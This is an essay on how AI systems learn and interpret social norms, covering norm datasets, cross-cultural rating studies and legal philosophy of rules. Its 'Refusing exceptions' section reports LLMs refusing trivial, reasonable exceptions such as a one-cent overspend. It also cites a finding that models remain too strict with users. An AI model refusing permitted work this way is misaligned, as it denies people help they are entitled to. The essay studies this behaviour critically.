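Each scenario in these studies gives only a behaviour and a place, but etiquette also depends on who is acting, what else they are doing and who is watching. *NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, or for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter should not drink soda while serving.

Invented figures show how all three can be true. Suppose people drink soda at work on 1,000 occasions, and on 50 of them the drinker is a waiter who is serving. If only those 50 are wrong, drinking soda at work is fine 95% of the time. Suppose also that waiters drink soda on 500 occasions, including the same 50. Then drinking soda is fine for waiters 90% of the time. But it is never fine for a waiter who is serving, and a learner who knew only the first two percentages would badly misjudge that case.

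Logicians call this kind of reasoning *non-monotonic* because a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was reasonable before, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Drinking coffee in a café seems normal, for example, until we learn that the drinker is a barista serving a customer.

Earlier collections of norms included fewer such details. For *Social Chemistry 101*, an influential collection that Forbes and colleagues published in 2020, annotators started from short everyday situations and wrote down what people should do in them. Ziems and colleagues class the resulting norms as independent of the situation. For NormBank, they reversed the procedure by giving annotators a behaviour and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asking for circumstances in which people would expect the behaviour, tolerate it or find it unexpected. For example, a patient should not spit while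 checking in but may have to when rinsing after treatment.

NormBank contains about 155,000 norms, but these cover a tiny part of what could matter. Its categories include 578 attributes that a person might have, such as an age bracket, a religion or dizziness. There are 166,753 ways to choose two of them, which is more than the number of norms in NormBank, even before considering places or behaviours. Some of these pairs are impossible, and most make no difference to any particular norm, but a learner still has to generalise from the combinations it has seen. An LLM may be able to do this because it has read about waiters, customers and drinks in many other contexts, but the mistakes about reading in church suggest that the generalisation sometimes fails.

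The people who write a list of norms also limit what goes into it. NormBank's annotators all lived in the United States. One of them marked honouring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, and another, apparently unfamiliar with the custom, marked it as unexpected. Disagreements like this look like noise in the data even when they arise because one annotator knows more about a culture than another.

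### Ninety societies

*NormAd* (2024), an early test of how well LLMs adjust to a country's manners, contained about 2,600 descriptions of social situations from 75 countries. Models at the time struggled to say whether the behaviour described was acceptable. Questions of this type cannot show whether a model knows *how much* more acceptable a behaviour is in one country than in another. Testing that requires graded ratings of the same behaviour in many countries.

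Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, collected such ratings from 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 150 scenarios, built from 15 behaviours in 10 situations. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, then asked four LLMs to estimate each society's average rating for each scenario:

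| | Spread between societies, as a share of the real spread | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios in one society | Average share of respondents it beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 58% |

The third column shows that the models were good at predicting which behaviour people within a given society would find more acceptable. But a model could achieve much of this with a single general rule of good manners, since most people anywhere object more to shouting than to talking. The first two columns measure how well the models predicted differences between societies. The models estimated these differences at less than half their real size, and predicted only weakly which societies were stricter about a given scenario.

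The second failing is the more serious one. If a forecaster is unsure how societies differ, it is sensible to place them close together. Let s be the spread of her estimates as a share of the real spread, and r their correlation with the truth. If her average over all societies is right, her mean squared error, in units of the real variance between societies, is

1 + s² − 2rs.

Someone who gave every society the same rating would have s = 0 and an error of 1. From the figures in the table, the models' errors would be between 0.91 and 1.00, so they would do little better than someone who ignored the country. The error is smallest when s equals r. Since r was only 0.23 to 0.33, the models' estimates were already too spread out, and exaggerating the differences between societies would have increased the error. This rough calculation uses averages over 150 scenarios, which hide the cases in which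 the models did well.

The models did best on kissing and flirting, where GPT-5's correlations were 0.62 and 0.58, and worst on ordinary talking, at 0.07. They generally predicted cultural differences better for behaviours that people regarded as potentially vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about these differences more explicitly. Travel guides warn visitors about kissing in public, for example, but hardly anybody writes about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so the pattern could have other explanations.

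GPT-5 had beaten 99.1% of people on American norms when it did not have to round its answers, but it beat an average of only 55% of respondents across the 90 societies. The scenarios, scales and samples differed, so culture does not explain the whole drop. Some of it also occurred because all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than respondents did. But GPT-5's results varied widely between societies, from beating 94% of respondents in its best to 5% in its worst.

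### Thinly documented communities

LLMs may know least about the places that appear least in their training text. The average correlation across scenarios was 0.86 to 0.91 in Western societies, depending on the model, but 0.76 to 0.79 in African ones. Errors were also smaller in more developed societies.

By another measure, however, the models captured what makes Western societies distinctive no better than what makes African societies distinctive. When people in a society rated a scenario one point above the average for all societies, the models' estimates rose by an average of only 0.18 to 0.29 points if the society was Western and 0.18 to 0.33 if it was African. Most of the advantage of developed societies also disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how strongly its people distinguished between scenarios. A model that applies the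 same general norms to every society will make accurate estimates for any society that happens to match them, even if it has learned nothing specific to that society.

That general idea leans American. When the researchers did not name a society, three of the models gave ratings closest to those they gave for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to those for Australia. But these default ratings were not especially close to Americans' own survey answers, and were closer to the models' estimates of those answers.

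Asking the models in the local language helped a little, raising the average correlation across societies by 0.04 to 0.12 in the 16 societies where the researchers tried it. Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a stricter test, because respondents in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models correctly identified how the two countries differed, whether prompted in English or Arabic.

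The models were also poor at estimating how norms had changed. For 26 of the societies, the researchers had ratings from about twenty years earlier. Three models got the direction of change right in 46% to 52% of scenarios, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got it right in 65%. Always guessing that norms had relaxed would have been right 56% of the time.

The survey is a limited guide to any whole society because about 70% of respondents were students and the samples were not nationally representative. It also does not cover the smaller communities where people learn most of their manners. Far less has been written about a care home in Algiers than about Algeria, and the home's norms may differ from the national average in ways that are not in any model's training data. An LLM can use its general knowledge to suggest possible norms for the home, but it would have to learn which ones apply by taking part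 in life there.

### From descriptions to scenes

A written scenario specifies which behaviour and setting to consider, but a robot would have to pick these out for itself. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using 1,853 questions about first-person videos. In one clip a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and the model must decide whether to step in, keep away, or get to dry ground first and help from there. It must also choose the best justification. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model tested, got both right on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Newer models may well do better.

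Rezaei and colleagues examined 100 tasks closely and attribute more than 70% of errors to normative reasoning and less than a quarter to perception. They also found that GPT-4o scored 39.8% with video and 21.0% with written descriptions of the same clips. Such results do not prove a fundamental limitation of language, although the researchers conclude that they do. An older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions and may have left out relevant details. Another model, o3-mini, scored 41.5% from the descriptions alone, better than GPT-4o did with video.

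Agents also have to act on the norms they know. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on ordinary errands in 550 simulated scenes. Each errand could be done politely or rudely, for instance by using a crosswalk or cutting across the road, and the instructions did not mention the norm. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. A hint about the general type of norm raised compliance to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%.

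These models had almost certainly read that people should queue and should not walk into private rooms. Unlike in NormGym, the norms were familiar, but the agents mostly failed to apply them until somebody reminded them. They never washed the dishes they had used unless they got a hint, although this may be partly because they took their instructions literally, and someone who asks a robot for one thing may not want it to do another.

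Zhao and colleagues then tested ways to help Gemini 3 Pro, which followed the norm in 21.6% of scenes on its own. Five relevant-looking entries from NormBank raised this only to 24.5%. A written description of the important objects and people, without any rule, raised it to 67.1%, nearly as much as stating the rule did. The researchers conclude that the model had more trouble spotting the relevant evidence than recalling general norms.

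This is probably right, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. A person wrote the descriptions and chose what to include, but nobody checked whether the NormBank entries were relevant to the scene. Mentioning that a room is private also comes close to saying that one should keep out. A fairer test would describe everything in view and leave the model to pick out the relevant details.

### Whether a learner needs a body

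Some theories of *embodied cognition* hold that people's concepts grow out of perceiving, moving and acting. Strong versions predict that nobody could understand social life without taking part in it. Strimling and colleagues think their results challenge this, since the models predicted Americans' ratings so well without any such participation. More moderate versions allow that a learner can pick up social knowledge from other people's descriptions of their experience, and the results are easily compatible with these.

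The challenge succeeds against the claim that a learner needs a body to predict how people rate described behaviour. It does not show that such knowledge could exist without anybody's bodily experience, because people with bodies wrote the text. The study also did not isolate text as the source of the knowledge. Developers usually train LLMs further on human feedback about their answers, which is a kind of social correction, and several of these models can also process images. To test what text alone can teach, researchers would need a model trained only on text.

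The models' mistakes are weak evidence that text is not enough to learn social norms. Strimling and colleagues suggest that some of the mistakes may mark the limits of learning from text, because they involve details that people know from experience. But GPT-5 was almost exactly right about reading in class, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by nearly five points. Neither model has a body, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain Gemini's error. The errors about mumbling and kissing at the movies are better candidates for such limits, because all four models made them.

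## Norms that need interpretation

By the end of her first month, our newcomer has seen a hundred verdicts on "do not disturb residents", and every reprimand followed a loud noise. She then finds a resident asleep next to a blaring radio and switches it off. He wakes up upset, because he can only sleep with the radio on. Switching it off made the room quieter, so it resembled the permitted acts, but it also disturbed the resident, as the forbidden acts had. She could not tell from her records which similarity mattered.

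Learners can apply a procedural norm by matching new cases to old ones, because the same few features decide every case. The features relevant to an interpretive norm change from case to case, and the cases are connected only by the norm's purpose or the meaning of its terms. How often a learner needs to consider that purpose or meaning depends on how many cases the wording can settle on its own. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how many it can settle, using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

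### Vehicles in the park

In 1958 H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller debated the rule "no vehicles in the park" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Hart thought general words have a *core* of settled meaning and a *penumbra* of debatable cases. An ordinary car is in the core of "vehicle", so anyone who knows English can tell that the rule forbids it. Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in the penumbra, so a judge has to decide on grounds other than the word's meaning, such as the rule's aim.

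Fuller replied that purpose matters even in the core. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet few people would think the rule keeps it out. Fuller thought we exclude ordinary cars easily only because we already have an idea of what the rule is for, such as keeping visitors safe. He also imagined a ban on sleeping in a railway station. One passenger nods off in his seat at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The wording covers only the passenger, although the ban is presumably aimed at people like the man with the pillow.

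Hart and Fuller's underlying disagreement was about whether people can say what the law is without making moral judgements. For a learner, the more practical question is how often she needs to know a rule's purpose. If Hart was right, she can handle most cases by understanding the words well, and so could a machine, but if Fuller was right, she can't be sure of any case without knowing the purpose.

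The truck memorial example shows that a rule's purpose can override its wording even in what looks like a core case, but not that people consult the purpose every time. A park keeper may turn cars away all year without thinking about safety, provided that he would notice an odd case. Noticing one takes more than knowing what "vehicle" means, but it doesn't require reasoning from the purpose each time. Hart could also answer that the memorial does break the rule, and that the officials should make an exception for it.

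In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave a reason why knowing a rule's purpose does not always tell a learner how to apply it either. He said that rules have an *open texture* because the people who write them cannot foresee every case and so have not fully settled what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet and was thinking of cars and buses. They never weighed that quiet against a child's pleasure in an electric toy car. When somebody brings one, officials have to choose between the two. Their choice makes the rule's aim more definite, so even a learner who knew everything the rule-makers had in mind would not know the verdict in advance.

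### Four ways to run out of guidance

"Do not disturb residents" can leave the newcomer without a clear answer for at least four reasons, and each calls for a different remedy.

The word "disturb" is *vague*. Care workers who whisper in the corridor disturb nobody and those who shout disturb everyone, but there is no exact volume at which disturbance begins. With more examples, the newcomer will learn roughly where colleagues start to object, but cannot learn an exact limit, such as 52 decibels, if nobody has set one. Knowing that the norm is meant to protect rest hardly helps, because rest comes in degrees too.

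A case may be *unforeseen*. Suppose the home installs ceiling speakers that softly remind residents to drink water. The manager was thinking of vacuum cleaners and noisy visitors when she wrote the rule. The reminders are hard to classify because nobody has considered whether an automatic reminder is an intrusion or a form of care, not because their volume is borderline. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the rule applies to them.

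An *exception* applies when the newcomer wakes a resident for essential medicine. The rule against disturbance covers this act, and the act works against the rule's purpose because the resident loses sleep. It is still permissible because another norm matters more here. The newcomer could not discover this exception by studying the rule about disturbance alone. She has to know the home's other norms and which of them take priority.

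The rule's wording and purpose can also conflict. Waking a resident who has asked to be woken when her daughter rings disturbs her in the plain sense of the word, but it does not wrong her if the rule is meant to protect residents' control over their own time. A worker who silently tidies a sleeping resident's drawers does not disturb her sleep, but does take away that control. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls a rule *overinclusive* where its wording covers harmless acts and *underinclusive* where it misses harmful ones.

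*Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how LLMs respond to users who want to get round rules, distinguishes several excuses for breaking the letter of a rule while keeping to its spirit. The rule-makers may not have considered the situation, as when a staff member takes a wheelchair user through an alarmed emergency exit during a fire drill because the accessible route is blocked. The person may know something that the rule-makers did not, or the rule may be misleadingly worded. A newcomer should be most careful when she thinks she knows something the rule-makers did not, since she could easily be wrong.

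### Rules and standards

People who write norms can choose how much interpretation to leave to others. Lawyers distinguish *rules* in a narrow sense, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, from *standards*, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A rule specifies in advance what it forbids, whereas a standard leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. The care home could replace "do not disturb residents" with "no vacuuming between one and four", which would turn part of an interpretive norm into a procedural one.

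The legal economist Louis Kaplow analysed the choice between rules and standards as a question of whether to put in the effort when writing the law or when applying it. A rule takes more effort to write than a standard and less to apply. If writing a rule takes an extra twenty hours and saves a quarter of an hour in each case, the time saved equals the extra time spent after 80 cases. Rules are therefore better suited than standards to situations that are common and alike.

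A rule will sometimes give the wrong result. The vacuuming ban stops a worker from vacuuming a room while its occupant is out, and it lets her vacuum at ten in the morning next to someone who was awake all night. Schauer argues that following the wording anyway can be the best policy, because people also make mistakes when they judge each case by the rule's purpose. Suppose the ban gives the wrong result in 10% of cases, while an experienced worker who relies on her own judgement is wrong in 4% and a newcomer in 20%. Then the experienced worker should use her judgement, and the newcomer should obey the ban. By the same reasoning, whether a machine should follow strict rules depends on how good its judgement is, and the answer can change as the machine improves.

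### Whether examples can fix a rule

A rule about vacuuming is easier to apply than a standard, but a famous philosophical argument seems to show that even the plainest rule leaves the next case open. It comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a pupil correctly adds 2 each time up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Saul Kripke turned this into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). It runs roughly as follows:

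1. Anyone who can add has done only finitely many sums. Suppose that one such person has never added a number as large as 57.
2. Her past answers fit addition, but they also fit infinitely many other rules. Kripke's example is *quaddition*, which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5.
3. Nothing else about her selects addition. Perhaps she once told herself to count the two heaps together, but "count" could also have a deviant meaning, and any instruction for interpreting "count" would raise the same problem. Mental images and feelings are no better.
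4. If she meant addition, some fact about her must make that true, and the fact must show what she *ought* to answer to 68 + 57, and not merely what she will answer.
5. So no fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer that agrees with what she meant.

The same trick works on the care home's rule against disturbing residents. We can say that an act *quisturbs* a resident if it disturbs her and involves no equipment bought after today. Every verdict so far fits a ban on quisturbing residents just as well as a ban on disturbing them. The two bans will differ only when somebody disturbs a resident using equipment bought after today, such as a new floor polisher.

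This is a stronger claim than learning theory's claim that a learner must assume something. The learning theorist accepts that the staff follow one rule and asks how the newcomer could identify it, while Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about which rule they follow.

One reply appeals to *dispositions*. Even if our adder has never come across 68 + 57, she would answer 125 if asked, so that is what she meant. Kripke objects that her dispositions are finite too, since she would die before finishing a long enough sum. She is also disposed to make mistakes. If a tired care worker would let the floor polisher pass at the end of a double shift, it doesn't follow that the rule permits it. It is hard to explain how someone could be wrong by appealing only to what she would do.

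Kripke's own answer, which he finds in Wittgenstein, relies on *communal practice*. We say that someone is adding when her answers agree with ours often enough, and her mistakes are the answers the rest of us would correct. Many philosophers find this unsatisfying for arithmetic, because it seems that a whole community could add wrongly. It is more plausible for social norms. If everybody in the care home treats the wall as the place to queue, then that is where the queue goes, and it makes little sense to say they might all be mistaken. The answer is only partly successful for interpretive norms. Staff who have talked over residents' heads for years can come to see that they were disturbing the residents all along. This discovery is hard to describe in a theory that defines a violation as whatever the staff object to.

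A third reply is that people have a *shared inductive bias*. They find "disturb" a natural category and "quisturb" a bizarre one, so they go on in the same way without considering the alternative. A ban on disturbing and a ban on quisturbing predict every verdict so far equally well, so only a learner's prior can separate them. Shared bias answers the practical worry about how people manage to learn rules from each other, but it does not answer the sceptic's question of why their shared way of going on is correct.

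None of this makes rules harder for machines than for people in principle. Engineers can inspect every number inside an LLM, but they learn only how it is disposed to answer, and premise 3 applies to a brain in the same way. Anyone who concludes from Kripke that a machine cannot follow a norm should conclude that a care worker can't either. There may be a difference in practice, because two people share a species and usually much of a culture, while a neural network may not find the same categories natural, though it may learn to from text written by people. Researchers can test this by giving people and models new cases and checking whether they apply the norm in the same way.

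### The spirit of a norm

Arnold and Scheutz (2023), in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, doubt that machines will learn to grasp the spirit of a norm from behaviour and feedback. By this they mean the largely unstated purposes and priorities that tell competent people how to follow the norm when circumstances change. A frequent interrupter whom a moderator has asked to stop talking misses the spirit of the request if he later refuses to answer a direct question. A shopper who takes twelve giant crates to a checkout for twelve items or fewer follows the letter of the rule but not its spirit. A delivery robot in Pittsburgh waited at a crossing, as it normally should, but stopped in the dip in the kerb and blocked a wheelchair user who was trying to get off the road.

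Their main target is *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine watches people, works out what rewards would explain their behaviour, and then pursues those rewards itself. They argue that:

- the learner cannot tell whether people do something because they must or because it suits them best, or whether they avoid it because it is forbidden or merely unrewarding;
- it therefore cannot generalise to cases it has never seen, such as pushing a distracted pedestrian out of the path of a truck when pushing people is normally wrong;
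- people who follow a norm in a foolish way get rolled eyes more often than punishment, so feedback about the spirit is faint;
- the situations in which a norm applies may have no single feature in common, as the places where people pay for goods include counters, scanners and a table on the pavement.

The first of these arguments overstates the difficulty. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, which was given the other agents' goals, separated many prohibitions from preferences, though it also inferred norms that did not exist, which confirms that the distinction is hard to draw from behaviour. The argument about features is weaker against neural networks than against hand-written lists of features, since a network can learn a category whose members share overlapping features but have no single feature in common.

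They also consider training LLMs on people's preferences between answers, and ask whether it would take a hundred comparisons or a thousand to teach "show her some respect". They expected only small improvements from this method, and the experiments described below bear on that prediction.

Their remaining argument is about accountability. People expect someone who departs from the letter of a norm to explain why, so that others can object. Arnold and Scheutz therefore favour hybrid systems, which learn from data but also represent norms explicitly and reason about them. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a later paper from Scheutz's laboratory, adds that a system with explicit norms can point to them when two conflict, whereas one that has only learned which actions to choose cannot represent the conflict. LLMs do not clearly belong to either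 group, because they can give reasons for a verdict and revise it when somebody objects, but those reasons may not be what produced the verdict. The same is true of people, but a care worker will still be available later to answer for her verdict.

### Why instructions are always incomplete

The manager could not avoid all this by writing better instructions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why by comparing the instructions that designers give to machines with contracts between people. A *complete* contract would specify what each party must do in every possible state of the world, and economists have long accepted that people can hardly ever write one. Nobody can think of every situation, and covering even the ones they do think of takes time. Some things that matter are impossible to describe precisely or to check afterwards. People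 may also leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or trust a court to fill it.

The same reasons apply to a *reward function*, the formula that tells a reinforcement-learning agent how good each outcome is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function doesn't account for vases. A human worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes would walk round the vase. She reads the contract as though it had an implied term against breaking things, because she knows what courts, employers and neighbours would think of her if she broke the vase.

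Adding a term about vases to the robot's reward function would not solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody will care about the vase, unless perhaps it is sacred to those patients. Adding only some of the missing terms can even make the robot behave worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that strong rewards for easily measured tasks draw effort away from other tasks. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time teaching creative problem-solving. Similarly, a care-home robot that lost points for every decibel might make no effort to avoid silent intrusions.

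Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should not try to load a community's norms into a machine, because they consider this as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They want machines that can fill gaps in their instructions by consulting the norms around them, as the worker did. Their diagnosis seems right, but those norms need interpreting too. A robot that knew it should respect sacred objects would still have to work out whether this vase was one. Filling the gaps in an instruction well therefore takes the same skill as applying an interpretive norm, and the robot needs that skill even when its instructions look procedural.

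### How people weigh wording against purpose

Hart and Fuller both made claims about how people ordinarily use rules, and researchers have since tested them. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe the usual design. Somebody bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Participants then judge four visitors:

| | Defeats the purpose | Respects the purpose |
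|---|---|---|
| Breaks the wording | dirty boots | brand-new shoes |
| Respects the wording | bare but filthy feet | bare, clean feet |

People rely on both a rule's wording and its purpose, according to an overview by Guilherme Almeida, Noel Struchiner and Ivar Hannikainen. Someone who followed only the wording would condemn the new shoes and excuse the filthy feet, and someone who followed only the purpose would do the opposite. When 200 volunteers judged cases like these, they had about a 62% chance of calling an act a violation if it broke only the wording, and a 22% chance if it defeated only the purpose. Opinion can also divide almost evenly, as when 48% of participants thought that a guide dog broke a restaurant's ban on dogs.

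These proportions are not stable. In a further experiment with 364 people, those who were not asked for a moral judgment rated both kinds of conflict at about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Among those who were also asked whether the person was morally blameworthy, ratings were higher for breaking only the wording, at 4.6, but still 3.5 for defeating only the purpose. Perhaps, once they could express blame separately, they treated "broke the rule" as a narrower question about the words.

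The time people have to answer also affects how they judge violations. In experiments that Brian Flanagan and colleagues published in 2023, some participants had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. Breaking a rule's wording raised the share of "violation" answers by about 48 percentage points among the hurried participants and 66 among the delayed ones. Defeating the rule's purpose raised it by 39 points among the hurried participants and 24 among the delayed ones. People seem to give more weight to purpose at first and become more literal after a little reflection.

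So neither Hart nor Fuller described everyone correctly. People usually give more weight to a rule's wording, as Hart might have expected, but its purpose influences their verdicts even when the wording is clear. There is no single human weighting that a machine should match, because a small change to the question alters the balance.

### The same cases for LLMs

Earlier studies had found that LLMs judged such cases much as people did, but the stories were already online when developers trained the models. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new ones. In one old story, a blind man brings his guide dog to a restaurant that bans dogs because unruly pets disturb customers, and another customer brings a naughty monkey. The new version replaces them with a disabled man with a service dog and a woman with a squawking parrot. The study covered four rules, each with all four combinations of wording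 and purpose. The researchers compared 115 people with four LLMs whose training data ended before the new stories existed, and ran each model 240 times.

The wording and the purpose of a rule both affected every model's verdicts, in the new stories as well as the old. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, where breaking it raised their ratings by 2.78 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.08 in the old ones. All four models shifted in the same direction. The researchers had neither planned nor expected this difference, so the models could hardly have memorised it.

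These were models from 2024, but the basic result held for smaller models released in 2025, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini. When Nunes and colleagues varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale, the models' ratings still correlated with people's average ratings at between 0.78 and nearly 1, with a median of 0.91. However, a judge could ignore a rule's purpose and still correlate highly with people. Suppose breaking the rule's wording raises people's average rating by 3 points and defeating its purpose raises it by 2. A judge who considered only the wording would correlate with them at 3/√(3² + 2²), or 0.83. The better evidence is that purpose had its own effect on every model's ratings under every set of instructions.

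The researchers also told models either that they had 4 seconds to answer or that they had to reflect for 15 seconds. Each model produced a single token either way, so the instruction could not give it more time to think. The answers of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change. Some other models became more literal when told to reflect, as people do, which might come from memorised human behaviour. Others changed in ways that people do not. In a last experiment, the researchers varied how much reasoning newer models could do before answering. GPT-5.5 and most of the others gave much the same verdicts at every level. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the wording slightly less weight when it reasoned more, whereas people give it more weight after a delay.

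Nunes and colleagues conclude that LLMs have some real competence with the concept of a rule. The results support this over the view that models merely repeat stories they have read. They are also evidence against Arnold and Scheutz's pessimism, since these models acquired their sense of a rule's spirit from text and feedback. But the new stories closely resemble the old ones, and service dogs are a familiar exception to bans on dogs. None of the cases was unforeseen in the way Hart's toy car was. The stories also state each rule's purpose, whereas our newcomer mostly has to discover it. A model that can use a stated purpose may still fail to discover an unstated one.

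### Refusing exceptions

A model can recognise the purpose of a rule in a story and still apply the rule literally when it has to act. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) had 303 people and a range of LLMs make decisions in six scenarios, each with ten degrees of exception. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, but 72.7% of the people would let a customer return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. In another, a friend had asked them to spend at most $10 on flour for a birthday cake, and 92.3% would buy it for $10.01. People's decisions also depended on the degree of exception. For example, 59.6% approved a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but only 9.4% approved one 15 miles outside.

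The models, which included GPT-4o, o1 and Claude Opus 4, usually refused regardless of the degree. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations of scenario and degree, than Claude models in 58, than Llama models in 55 and than Gemini models in 48. Asking a model to reason as a consequentialist did not help. When asked to do so, GPT-4o argued that spending the extra cent could upset the friend and damage trust.

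These results are for models from 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for current ones. Some of the models' strictness was also defensible. The human participants were given hypothetical questions and had no boss to answer to. Of those participants, 79.1% said they would pay benefits to a family whose income was one dollar over the limit, but a real benefits officer who did so might be breaking the law. An agent with delegated authority has reason to be stricter than someone who is merely asked whether a rule was broken, though this does not justify refusing to buy the flour.

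Training made the models more flexible. DiSorbo and colleagues fine-tuned some of them on people's answers, which worked markedly better when the training examples included people's explanations. With only 50 such examples, OpenAI's models also made more human-like decisions in unrelated scenarios. One would expect this if interpretation depends on purpose. Answering "yes" to the torn shirt fits many policies, including accepting every return. Adding "it wasn't the customer's fault" excludes most of those policies and gives a reason that also applies to a broken lamp. The explanations may have helped partly because they gave the models more text to learn from. Comparing them with equally long but irrelevant explanations would test that.

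*Blind Refusal* reports that LLMs are still too strict, refusing to help users get round rules even when the rules are unjust or absurd.

### Getting the same answer twice

Newcomers can also be inconsistent, and so can LLMs. This became a practical matter when the American judge Kevin Newsom asked an LLM what "landscaping" ordinarily means, in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open-weight models and GPT-4 on 138 insurance disputes of this kind, which 1,338 Americans had already judged. Each question was asked in nine ways, for instance by swapping "yes or no" for "no or yes". These slight changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' verdicts were at best moderately correlated with people's.

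This seems to contradict Nunes and colleagues, whose models coped well with changes to their instructions, but both the models and the cases differ. Whether a satnav is a car "accessory" is a borderline question about the word's meaning, in Hart's penumbra, whereas a service dog is clearly a dog. People are also less certain about borderline cases, and small influences matter more to anyone who is undecided. Making the models more consistent might not be enough. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that asking an LLM for the ordinary meaning presupposes one correct answer, and some disputes persist even among people who agree on what a rule is for.

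A model's verdict on whether a rule was broken can also depend on which other rules it sees. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) describes LLMs that judged whether a scenario violated a rule, once with that rule alone and once with the full set of rules. Adding the other rules significantly changed the verdicts for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly always made them more lenient. Many of the large shifts were on rules about style, such as "be warm", but the models also became more lenient about a rule on preventing imminent harm.

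The paper treats these shifts as inconsistency, but some of them may be good interpretation, because exceptions to a norm come from other norms. A colleague who had read only "do not disturb residents" would condemn someone for waking a resident, and would rightly relent after reading the rule about essential medicine. To distinguish inconsistency from good interpretation, researchers would need scenarios in which no other rule gives a reason to depart from the one in question. If the models were still more lenient in those scenarios, they would be making a mistake.

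Courts have the same problem with judges, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the ways American law limits it. Some laws outrank others, so federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Courts follow earlier rulings, and judges share interpretive strategies, from broad theories about text and purpose to rules of thumb for reading statutes. A care home could similarly rank its norms and record its decisions about hard cases. If the manager rules that the water reminders must stop during afternoon naps, the next newcomer can look up the ruling. She will still have to decide whether it covers the new speaker that reads out the dinner menu, and she will decide better if the manager also recorded the reason for the ruling.

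## Norms whose terms are disputed

The manager's recorded rulings help the next newcomer as long as the staff agree on what a rule is for. With "treat residents with dignity", they may agree on the purpose and still disagree about what "dignity" means, as when one colleague finds "sweetheart" degrading and another finds it kind. The word "harassment" in a staff handbook causes the same kind of disagreement, as does a promise to share the Christmas shifts fairly. One nurse thinks a fair rota gives everybody the same number of shifts, another thinks it spares the parents of small children, and a third would assign shifts first to whoever had last Christmas off.

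### Thick terms and contested terms

Someone who calls a remark degrading criticises it and also says something about what kind of remark it was. Philosophers call concepts that do both of these things *thick*. Vayrynen (2016), in *Thick Ethical Concepts*, gives kind, tactful, selfish, boorish and cruel as examples, and contrasts them with *thin* concepts such as good and wrong, which evaluate without describing much. A carer who quietly steals from residents does wrong, but nobody would call the theft boorish. ("Fair" is thinner than "degrading", though it still says more than "good".)

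Philosophers disagree about how description and evaluation combine in a word like "degrading". On a *two-component* analysis, calling an act degrading says that it has certain neutral features and expresses disapproval of it for having them. A machine could then learn to detect the features and leave the disapproval to people. Others think that no list of neutral features defines the word, in which case the two tasks could not be separated this way.

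People may agree about a thick term, and everyone in the home might name the same visitors as rude. But people go on disputing some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, which the philosopher W. B. Gallie called *essentially contested* in 1956. He imagined a championship without points, in which the title belongs to whichever team plays best. Each team has its own way of playing, and its supporters think playing well means playing that way. They keep trying to win over the other teams' supporters, and nobody can settle the matter by counting.

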